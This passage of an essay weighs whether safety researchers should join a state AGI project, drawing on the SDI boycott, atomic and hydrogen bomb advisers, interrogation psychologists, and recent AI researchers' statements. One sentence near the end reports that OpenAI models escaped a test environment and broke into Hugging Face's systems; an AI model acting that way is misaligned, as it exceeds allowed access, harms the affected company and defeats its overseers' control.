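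The organisers cared more about Congress. The table shows the Pentagon's share of SDI funding and omits a smaller amount for the Department of Energy. Congress normally approves the budget for each fiscal year during the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($bn) | Appropriated ($bn) | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
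| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |

Congress refused almost a quarter of the SDI funding request for 1985, before the boycott started. It then doubled SDI's funding for 1986, while the pledge was spreading across the country. The share of the request that it granted fell noticeably for 1987. If Congress had approved 78 percent of that request, as it had for 1985, SDI would have received about $500 million more.

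The boycott could account for only part of that shortfall, because legislators could have wanted a smaller SDI for reasons unrelated to physicists' views. The new Gramm-Rudman deficit-reduction law had put pressure on the whole federal budget. The space shuttle Challenger had exploded in January 1986, and other rocket failures had added to doubts about a defence that relied on launches. The Soviet Union was offering to cut its offensive weapons if the United States agreed to extend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted SDI. The administration's requests were also rising steeply, so Congress could grant a smaller share of them and still increase SDI's budget.

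The laboratory letter has a more direct connection to Congress than the pledge does. Senators Daniel Evans and J. Bennett Johnston hosted the news conference where the letter's sponsors presented it. Before the letter was finished, the two senators had assembled 48 senators who wanted to hold the Pentagon's SDI budget to about $3 billion, close to the $3.2 billion that Congress approved. The scientists gave this existing coalition expert support for its position.

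The American Physical Society's study of laser and particle-beam weapons came too late to explain the lower share for 1987. Jay Orear, a Cornell physicist, had worried that the study would legitimise SDI. In *APS and SDI*, a letter printed in Physics Today in 1986, he argued that if the society set up a committee without first warning the public, people would infer that SDI might work. He wanted the society to call the idea of a perfect shield a hoax.

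*Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, in The Scientist, reported that the 1987 study found scientists still knew too little to judge whether such weapons could ever work as part of a defence system. This hurt SDI because officials had been more optimistic. The society's doubts were also harder to dismiss because it had kept an open mind for two years. Later that year, Scribner wrote in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* that studies by respected experts had made many members of Congress aware of the programme's declining technical credibility. Even so, Congress granted a slightly larger share of the programme's funding request for 1988 than it had for 1987.

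The boycott also seems to have had little effect on public opinion. In January 1985, 62 percent of Americans told pollsters that a Star Wars system could work. In November, after months of campus campaigning, 58 percent still thought so.

The boycott probably helped legislators to justify slower growth in the programme's budget, which many of them already wanted. The programme survived both the boycott and Reagan's departure. Congress appropriated $4.1 billion for 1992, which was more, before adjusting for inflation, than in any year of Reagan's presidency, although the Soviet Union had collapsed by the end of 1991.

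### Grants and staff posts

A professor could refuse an SDI grant and keep her salary and her freedom to criticise. If she accepted, she still kept most of that freedom, because Ionson had promised that campus research would stay unclassified. Opponents of SDI therefore lost much less when a physicist took the money than opponents of a state AGI project would lose if a safety researcher took a secret government job.

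Refusing was also easier for the physicists to justify than it is for safety researchers. Most of the signers were not needed for the work, and nobody expected those who were to make SDI less dangerous by taking part. If a weaker physicist took the grant instead, the laser might be slightly less likely to work, which would hardly have troubled people who thought SDI would provoke an arms race. A safety researcher can't ignore the replacement argument as the physicists could, because her substitute might overlook a danger she would have caught.

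Another advantage SDI's critics had was that they could tell Congress the shield would not work, which gave even legislators who feared the Soviet Union a good reason to save the money. Opponents of a state AGI project mostly fear that it will succeed in building something it can't control, and a government worried about a rival may hear in that warning only that the technology works.

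## Earlier state programmes that cautious experts joined

Most of the physicists who refused SDI money had never worked on the programme, so American nuclear weapons and the interrogation of prisoners after 11 September 2001 are better evidence of what a cautious expert achieves from inside. In both cases, experts with scruples worked for the government, and some of them objected. Enough of the formerly secret records are now public to compare what these experts did with what outsiders could see at the time.

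### The atomic bomb, 1944 and 1945

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that by late 1944 it was evident that the Germans had given up their bomb project, so he asked to go home. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Rotblat refuted it easily, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

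Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear. Outsiders learned nothing from his resignation because they did not know the project existed. The only reason his colleagues heard for it concerned his wife, so it could hardly encourage them to follow him, and the work went on as before. He had more influence later as a founder of the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

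Rotblat also asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most of those with moral qualms about the bomb told him they were curious to see whether it would work, and meant to join the debate about its use after the test. Others meant to wait until Japan had surrendered. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Those who postponed their objections until after the test had only three weeks to raise them before the bombing of Hiroshima.

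Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did object before the bomb was used. In *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement against nuclear weapons. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and accepted that the United States might still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. Their estimate that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead was good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

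The project's officials kept the report secret and censored even the secret copies. They inked out one sentence, and where the text described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, they changed "million" to "thousand".

Franck's group was also late. The Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up in May to advise him on atomic policy, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The question of a demonstration went to the committee's Scientific Panel of Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who answered on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they fairly reported that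 their fellow scientists were divided, and disclaimed any special competence in political or military matters. But they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it.

Five days later the Interim Committee agreed with the panel about military use, according to a history by OSTI, the Department of Energy's office for scientific information. Its only decision on disclosure was that President Truman should mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet Union at the Potsdam conference. The committee adopted the advice that matched its existing view and weakened the rest, and the panel's members had no power to make it follow either part.

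In June 1945 the panel's support reassured officials, who could now turn down a demonstration on the authority of four eminent physicists, three of them Nobel laureates. The public knew nothing about the panel or the bomb at the time, so the wider legitimation came later, when Stimson defended the bombing in Harper's Magazine in February 1947 and quoted the panel's conclusion that there was no acceptable alternative.

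Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb effort, tried to reach Truman directly. The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July 1945, had 70 signatures including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself.

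Groves, the general in charge of the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its slow progress from Szilard to Compton, to the army officer Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves's secrecy rules had also unintentionally limited the number of possible signers, because they kept many employees from knowing that they were making a bomb.

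At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little about politics. Oppenheimer had himself just advised the government on how to use the bomb. He seems to have thought scientists should give such advice only when officials asked for it, which let officials choose the scientists they heard from.

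Some signers were probably punished for speaking up. Two later lists in the government's files classify them as "Important" or "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details with the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few signers continued in weapons work after the war, though some had moral objections and would have left anyway.

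None of these objections changed how the United States used the bomb in August 1945. The scientists became much more effective once the bomb was no longer secret and most of them had gone back to universities. In December 1945, veterans of the project founded the Federation of American Scientists to campaign for international control of nuclear energy. Working on the project had given them knowledge that no other critics had, but they could not use it in public until the war was over.

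### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 led to a dispute over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

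No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949) was willing to endorse the proposal to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six wrote that the United States should never produce such a bomb, which "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the American commitment not to build it to depend on the Soviet response to a joint pledge. All eight supported other nuclear weapons, and in the same report they urged the Atomic Energy Commission to consider producing more bomb material and to speed up work on battlefield atomic weapons. Opposing a nuclear weapon was therefore out of character for them, and their objection should have been more persuasive than a pacifist's.

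They also thought the weapon had a better than even chance of working within five years, so they could not argue, as SDI's critics did, that the money would be wasted.

The committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, but the debate stayed mostly secret. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) could not settle the question and referred it to the president. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who wanted the bomb, wrote to him separately. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he pointed out that the Scientific Panel of 1945, which included some of the present advisers, had called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects for study. Strauss was using what Oppenheimer and Fermi had said in secret in 1945 to weaken their current advice.

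The scientists had changed their minds more than once. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Fermi supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by early 1947 and tried to prevent it in October 1949. Anyone who expected him to hold a fixed cautious position would have misread his presence on the committee for much of that time.

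Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Bethe says in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that Truman also directed the General Advisory Committee not to discuss its reasons, and that Oppenheimer obeyed very strictly. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had sent word urging him not to resign or make public statements. *The Oppenheimer Case* recounts that he offered to give up the chairmanship a few months after the decision, because he felt uneasy leading a committee that now advised on a programme he had opposed. He stayed until 1952.

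For those two years Oppenheimer, the most famous physicist in America, chaired the hydrogen bomb's scientific advisers, and most people had no way to learn that the whole committee had secretly advised against the bomb. This is the closest the nuclear case comes to what opponents of joining a state AGI project fear. Outsiders first read the committee's strongest words in 1954, after the government had withdrawn Oppenheimer's security clearance and published the hearings. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* then quoted the line that a super bomb "should never be produced". The full report was still "recently declassified" when the physicist Herbert York discussed it in the 1970s, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

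It is hard to say how much the advisers' silence mattered. Truman had made his decision before the public could react to their involvement, and the Soviet bomb had frightened Congress. The secret advice also had little restraining effect, at most helping to prolong the argument by three months.

### Why Hans Bethe joined

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos, publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman announced work on it. In Scientific American he asked whether a country that claimed to stand for human decency could introduce "this weapon of total annihilation". The Atomic Energy Commission ordered cuts. The magazine had to stop the presses and burn 3,000 copies, according to *Hydrogen Bomb*, a newspaper report of April 1950. Bethe began working on the bomb that summer.

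Bethe gave different reasons at different times. In 1954 he testified that his main motive had been to prove the bomb impossible, which he thought would make the United States safer than having it. In one respect this is a better reason than the replacement argument, because a researcher who succeeds ends the programme instead of making it slightly less dangerous. The hope was also reasonable in 1950. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, checked the calculations behind Teller's design that year on his own initiative and found that they were wrong, which delighted Bethe.

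But the laboratory's staff kept preparing a test of one part of the design, although the rest now looked hopeless. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Bethe recalls meeting "almost universal hostility" when he defended the advisers' view there in April 1950. In early 1951, Teller and Ulam found a design that would work. This ended Bethe's hope, but he stayed because he believed that a country in a race must try to win it. He led the theoretical work that followed, according to *In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005). The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

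One weakness of Bethe's plan was that he had not said what he would do if the bomb turned out to be possible, and someone who can prove that a design fails can usually help to repair it. A safety researcher who joined a state AGI project to show that its model could not be controlled would face the same problem if she found a way of controlling it that was only partly convincing.

Bethe also gave the replacement argument almost word for word. He said that if he didn't work on the bomb, "somebody else would", and that at Los Alamos he might be "a force for disarmament". He added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". The encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* dates the remark to 1968, so it may be partly a later justification. His own history partly supports the claim about replacement. The theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 in 1950, and he credited a large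 group with solving the final design's difficulties. The bomb would probably have been built without him, perhaps a little later.

Hans Bethe did become a force for disarmament, but mainly outside Los Alamos. In 1957, as a member of President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, he prompted a government study of a nuclear test ban and then chaired it. His panel designed the first system for detecting violations, and in 1963 the superpowers banned all tests except those underground. His work on the hydrogen bomb must have helped his standing with officials. But he had already run the theoretical division that designed the first atomic bombs, so he might have had nearly as much influence if he had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

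In 1995, Bethe called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from developing nuclear weapons. He said individuals could still influence events by withholding their skills. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that somebody else would do the work.

### Psychologists and interrogation

The nuclear scientists had doubts, but their main job was to build weapons. Some of the psychologists and doctors who took part in American interrogations after 2001 are a closer match for safety researchers, because part of their job was to keep the interrogations within limits.

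The CIA held suspected members of al-Qaeda in secret prisons, and the military held hundreds of men at Guantánamo Bay. Two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed the CIA's harshest methods and used them on prisoners themselves. They were not cautious, but the CIA also had medical and psychological staff who monitored the prisoners. At Guantánamo, psychologists and psychiatrists on behavioural science consultation teams advised interrogators. Their defenders argued that a trained observer would notice when an interrogator was going too far.

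Government lawyers made these observers part of the legal case for the methods. On 1 August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel secretly advised the CIA that it could use ten methods, including waterboarding, on the prisoner Abu Zubaydah. American law defines torture as an act specifically intended to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering. The lawyers reasoned that an interrogator who honestly believed his method would not cause such suffering lacked the necessary intent, and could show that belief by relying on expert advice. They noted that the CIA had consulted psychologists about the methods, had assessed Zubaydah's mental state, and would have a medical expert present to stop the session if necessary.

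An expert's presence therefore helped the CIA even if the expert never stopped a session. It made severe harm seem less likely, and it gave interrogators a defence if such harm occurred.

Criticism from the CIA's medical staff strengthened the legal case for its interrogation programme. In 2004 the agency's inspector general reported complaints from its medical office. Staff there said that nobody had consulted them when the programme began, that the agency had probably misrepresented how much the psychologists knew about waterboarding, and that there was no reason to think such frequent use was medically safe. The agency involved the office more closely and wrote more detailed rules. In May 2005 the Justice Department issued new secret opinions, which again found the methods lawful and relied heavily on screening and monitoring by medical and psychological staff. The monitoring may well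 have protected some prisoners from worse injuries, but it also helped the lawyers approve methods that might have been harder to defend without it.

About six weeks later, the American Psychological Association publicly endorsed psychologists' involvement. A task force on ethics and national security met for three days in June 2005, and the association's board adopted its report within days instead of waiting for the larger elected council. The task force condemned torture but said that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators, and that one of their central roles was to help keep the process "safe, legal, and ethical for all participants". Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

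The association's ethics code at the time let psychologists follow the law if it conflicted with their professional ethics and they could not resolve the conflict. Psychologists could therefore rely on the government's lawyers to tell them what was permissible, while those lawyers were citing psychologists and doctors as evidence that the methods were permissible. The public could read the task force's reassurance in 2005 but not the legal opinions, which the Obama administration released in April 2009.

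The two endorsements had separate origins. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote about the CIA and did not rely on the task force, which dealt mostly with the military. There is no evidence that the task force's members as a group had seen the secret opinions.

The association later hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, to investigate. In July 2015 he concluded that some of its officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the ethical guidelines loose enough not to constrain the department further. He thought that they mainly wanted to please the department, which employed many psychologists, and that they had avoided finding out whether abuse was continuing. Several people he criticised, including military psychologists, reject these findings and sued for defamation. They argue that the guidelines supported military rules that already protected detainees.

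### Professionals who did restrain abuse

There is good evidence for part of that defence. In late 2002 Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, became alarmed by the interrogation of a prisoner at Guantánamo. He warned that interrogators who start using force tend to use more of it. His director took the concerns to the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, in December. Mora argued against the methods inside the Pentagon for weeks, and on 15 January 2003 he threatened to put his legal objections in writing. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, withdrew his approval of the harshest methods the same day, about six weeks after giving it.

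Gelles later served on the association's task force, so at least one member with military ties had a record of resisting abuse. His success is the clearest case here of a cautious insider changing what the state did. But circumstances helped him: he worked for a criminal investigation service outside the interrogators' chain of command, his director supported him, and Mora could create a document that Rumsfeld did not want to exist. His success was also only partial, because Rumsfeld approved a narrower list of methods that April.

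The consultants at Guantánamo had a weaker position. In October 2002, a psychiatrist and a psychologist there, under pressure from their superiors to propose harsh interrogation methods, wrote a memorandum that did so but warned that the methods could cause lasting harm. Commanders drew on the memorandum when they requested permission to use harsh methods, and the warning had no visible effect. Larry James, an army psychologist who arrived in 2003, later wrote that he had stopped abuses and retrained interrogators. He may well have, but most of the evidence for the extent of his influence comes from him.

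In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association adopted rules against direct participation in interrogations. As defenders of the replacement argument would predict, the Pentagon responded that it would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists, since the psychologists' association still allowed the work.

In 2008, members of the psychologists' association voted 8,792 to 6,157 to keep colleagues out of prisons that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human-rights body. The association's leaders did little to enforce this. In August 2015, after Hoffman's report, its council voted 157 to 1, with James opposed, to ban psychologists from joining national security interrogations. By the end of the year, the general responsible for Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from a wide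 range of work with detainees, and Pentagon officials had asked the association to reconsider.

So when one profession refused, the other took over the work, and most of the experts were gone only after both had refused. The second refusal came too late to stop the abuse, since President Obama had already banned the CIA's methods in January 2009. It also stopped military psychologists from giving detainees mental-health treatment. In 2018 the association's council considered allowing this treatment again but decided against it.

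### Authority, secrecy and freedom to leave

The nuclear advisers had access to the highest officials but no authority over them. Truman could overrule his scientific advisers' unanimous opposition without giving a public reason. A safety researcher joining a state AGI project might therefore ask for a veto. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. She also wants a dissent channel that requires the project to resolve objections, not just record them, and a representative who speaks for objectors and keeps them anonymous.

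A board like that would have put the 1949 committee in a far stronger position. But in the interrogation case, the monitors' power to stop a session helped make the methods look lawful, which suggests that officials would cite the board's approval whenever anyone questioned the AGI project. This is fine if the board sometimes refuses approval. If it never does, outsiders will need to know whether nothing dangerous came before it or its members were afraid to say no.

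The documents that outsiders needed usually became public after the decisions they concerned.

| Secret document | Written | When outsiders could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1946, in an edited version |
| Scientific Panel's advice on using the bomb | June 1945 | 1947, in part |
| General Advisory Committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb | October 1949 | 1954 in part, the 1970s in full |
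| Legal opinions on CIA interrogation | 2002 and 2005 | 2009 |

Secrecy kept the public from hearing scientists' assurances about the atomic bomb as well as their objections. The scientists' presence could not win public support for the bomb in 1945 because the public had never heard of it. The public would probably know about a state AGI project, since a government that wanted money from Congress would have to admit that the project existed. In that respect, it would be more like the hydrogen bomb programme after January 1950.

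Most of the civilians could leave, but leaving accomplished little if they couldn't explain why. Rotblat left with a false story, and Oppenheimer stayed at least partly because the government did not want an embarrassing resignation. Uniformed psychologists could not simply resign from a posting, but they belonged to a licensed profession. When the association finally changed its rules, a psychologist who broke them risked her career, and the military had to take that into account. AI safety researchers have no licence and no professional body that could make a joint refusal binding, so they would have to rely on one another's promises.

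### Famous cases are not a sample

These cases are well known because something went badly wrong or because somebody objected dramatically. Governments published much of the evidence only after a scandal, a hearing or an investigation. An adviser who quietly talked a minister out of a reckless plan would leave few traces, and historians would have little reason to look for them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that cautious experts join 100 dangerous state programmes and restrain 40 of them. If each failure has a 30 percent chance of becoming famous and each success has a 5 percent chance, historians will write about 18 failures and 2 successes. A reader of those histories would conclude that insiders fail nine times out of ten, when they fail six times out of ten.

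Insiders' memoirs can also bias the record in favour of joining, because people who stayed in a programme have a reason to remember the harm they prevented. Bethe and James both published defences of their choices, while the scientists who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb mostly left no comparable record of what their refusal achieved. Officials also choose whom to invite, so the experts who got inside were probably more willing to compromise than those who did not.

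A better test would start with a set of cases chosen without regard to outcome, such as every scientific advisory committee that a defence department set up over twenty years. Historians could then record what each committee advised, what officials did next and what the public knew at the time. They would have to wait decades for the records of classified committees, and an AGI project may be over long before then.

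## What AI researchers have said and done

AI researchers often explain their career choices online within weeks, whereas the public waited years to read what the nuclear scientists had advised. These statements show why some researchers joined AI developers or governments. There is also a good public record of how officials reacted when companies limited their military work. No safety researcher is publicly known to have received an offer from a state AGI project, so all of this evidence comes from companies, their military contracts or government bodies that test AI.

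### Reasons for joining

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI. He thought governments could help by bringing the risks into the open and coordinating the companies, and that senior technical people were scarcer working close to policy than in company safety teams. All but one of the many people he asked for advice favoured the institute.

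Another of Irving's reasons would count against joining a state AGI project. Safety work at companies had made him uneasy because it also sped up AI, even though he thought the arguments for it were often correct. He found it "a personal relief" to do work he was confident was good overall. The institute tests other developers' models and doesn't build AGI, so its staff largely avoid that conflict. A researcher in a state AGI project would face it, and would work for a competitor in the race that Irving hoped governments would help slow.

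Irving now spends most of his time researching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If a testing institute publishes such research, a state AGI project can use it without employing the researcher. Someone who fears legitimising the project could help it this way, though she would not see its secret models.

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is a closer comparison, because Anthropic builds advanced AI. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly studying AI risk. He left at the end of October 2025 and joined Anthropic in mid-November to help design the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. One danger he listed was that safety-focused staff signal "an inaccurate degree of endorsement" of their employer, which leads people to trust it too much.

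He tried to limit this by publishing his disagreements. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He had the impression that he worried more about AI escaping human control than most people at Anthropic did, and he thought he might have pushed harder for regulation.

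Someone who fully trusted Anthropic would not have written this, so it should change a careful reader's beliefs. But Carlsmith did endorse the company to some degree. He thought it was probably good for the world on balance, and he felt more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors. Outsiders were therefore right to take his move to Anthropic as mildly good news about the company, but they should not have inferred much more, because he also said he would not rule out a job in which he did good just because the employer did net harm.

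Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could publish. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. A classified project could hardly offer these terms. A researcher could publish her disagreements before she joined, but she would need permission to update them with anything she learned inside, and her statement would gradually go out of date.

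Carlsmith accepted a conflict of interest when he decided to take Anthropic shares for now, since they could lose value if the company put safety ahead of sales. Some readers objected. Staff on a government salary at a state project would not have this conflict. That should make their judgement more reliable, but it would also make their presence more reassuring, whether or not the project deserved that trust.

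### Principles for staying and leaving

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on its safety teams. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he describes imagining himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler and then watches the destruction of Hiroshima. Because a calculation of expected consequences could plausibly have justified joining that project, he distrusts such calculations. He prefers rules that limit the damage if he is misinformed or influenced by his colleagues.

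Several of his eight principles apply directly to a state AGI project. Under them, its leaders should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can. He thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders failed to do this because they kept it secret from most of Congress. If leaders justify the project as a race, they should write down the conditions under which they would stop, check how close the rival really is, and seriously try diplomacy. They should impose a significant risk on others only if there is overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggests that benefits ten times the harms might be enough, a margin that allows for badly wrong estimates.

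That margin would make a large difference to a career decision, though Saunders did not propose it for that purpose. In the earlier break-even example, a researcher did net harm only if her joining lowered the opposition's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. If she required her expected benefit to be ten times the expected harm, she should refuse unless her joining lowered that chance by a tenth of a point or less.

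He also lists warning signs that someone can no longer uphold their principles, including being denied important information, being isolated from power, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. He thinks the safest response is usually to leave. The first sign would be hard to use in a classified project, because officials there routinely tell staff only what they need for their own work. A researcher would see it from her first day even if the project were well run.

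Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI fairly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who wanted to stay. He changed his mind when he learned that departing employees could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to withdraw those terms after they became public and people inside and outside the company protested. Public protest would be much less likely to free a researcher from a secrecy agreement with the government, because breaking one can be a crime.

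The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives advice about joining AI companies rather than state projects. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), it answers "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety, governance and security, but warns that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems. It thinks that wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

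The charity also rejects a version of the replacement argument, the claim that harmful work makes no difference if somebody else would do it anyway. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent. The same facts favour accepting a post that reduces risk. An applicant to a state AGI project therefore has to decide whether the post she has been offered would reduce risk or do harm, and she can't judge that from a job title such as "head of safety".

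Saunders and 80,000 Hours both suggest working for government, in bodies that can assess AI companies' work independently, as an alternative to working for the companies. If the government built AGI itself, its safety staff would lose much of that independence.

### Safety researchers in the US government

80,000 Hours mentions the risk that working at a company may make governments distrust a candidate later. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. He left in less than a week, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials demanded his resignation after the White House realised where he had worked. The administration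 was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

His replacement, Chris Fall, was a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and the administration has not explained why. Since then, the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director of the centre.

Opponents of joining assume that a government would want a safety researcher's reputation. The treatment of Burns suggests that this White House cared more about his link to a company it distrusted than about his reputation. Whether a researcher's name helps a project or leads to the researcher's dismissal may depend on the president. In 2024, President Biden's Commerce Department announced that Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI follow human intentions, would be head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor.

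Even researchers who keep their jobs may see the conditions change. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

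Irving joined a testing body mainly to make risks public. An American researcher who joined CAISI for that reason would have lost the ability to do so within months, even though the centre does not build AI and its work was not secret at first. Promises of openness at a state AGI project would be at least as easy to withdraw, unless Congress wrote them into law.

### When insiders strengthen the opposition

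A critic who takes a job with an AI developer may still help its opponents. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Carlsmith favoured the right kind of global ban but had not signed, because he wanted to think through how much public support a safe technology should need.

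Few insiders were willing to call publicly for a halt. In an online discussion in late 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said it would be a shock if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for everyone to stop, including their own employer. The researcher thought such appeals would probably either go unnoticed or reduce the person's influence inside the company. An advocate of a halt replied that several elected officials had remarked on the absence of such appeals from company staff. The only evidence for this is the advocate's account of private conversations, but if it is accurate, these officials are already treating insiders' silence as a sign that the danger is tolerable, as the argument about legitimation predicts.

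The DeepMind researcher also explained why silence is a poor guide to what staff believe. Large companies tend to let employees speak to journalists only if they trust them to avoid embarrassing headlines, and press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. The researcher thought audiences should assume that a company's employees are not fully speaking their minds. A legislator who has never worked with a press office may not assume this.

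Many more insiders signed a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which launched on 28 July 2026 with over 1,100 signatures from company staff and had more than 1,200 by the next day. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now.

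More than twenty times as many people signed as the DeepMind researcher had thought possible for a call to stop, but signing was much easier because the request was weaker and some of the signers' own bosses had made it. It also came shortly after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the danger was in the news.

The statement was newsworthy because of its signers' jobs. Nolan identified them as employees of the leading laboratories in her opening sentence and then named the most senior. Tyler Johnston, an outside critic who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told her that such agreement among bitter rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to". He was using insiders' testimony as evidence, and it was persuasive partly because their employers profit from building AI quickly.

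Legislators have cited insiders' warnings in calling for limits on AI. After the November elections, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people could lose control of superintelligent machines. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more of the companies' "engineers and scientists" would have to warn Congress before it acted. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill in September to do both, cited the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023.

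Neither Wang nor the signers of the July statement had asked for a pause or a ban. Ansari took a company executive's description of the danger and proposed a much stronger remedy. This is good evidence that people inside AI companies can help the opposition without joining it. But Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained to his followers that Wang had said nothing about Meta stopping or the government intervening. He wanted the public debate to stop taking its cues from the industry. If insiders' mild proposals come to seem like the most a reasonable person could ask for, they may weaken campaigners who want more.

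### Whether staff of a classified project could do the same

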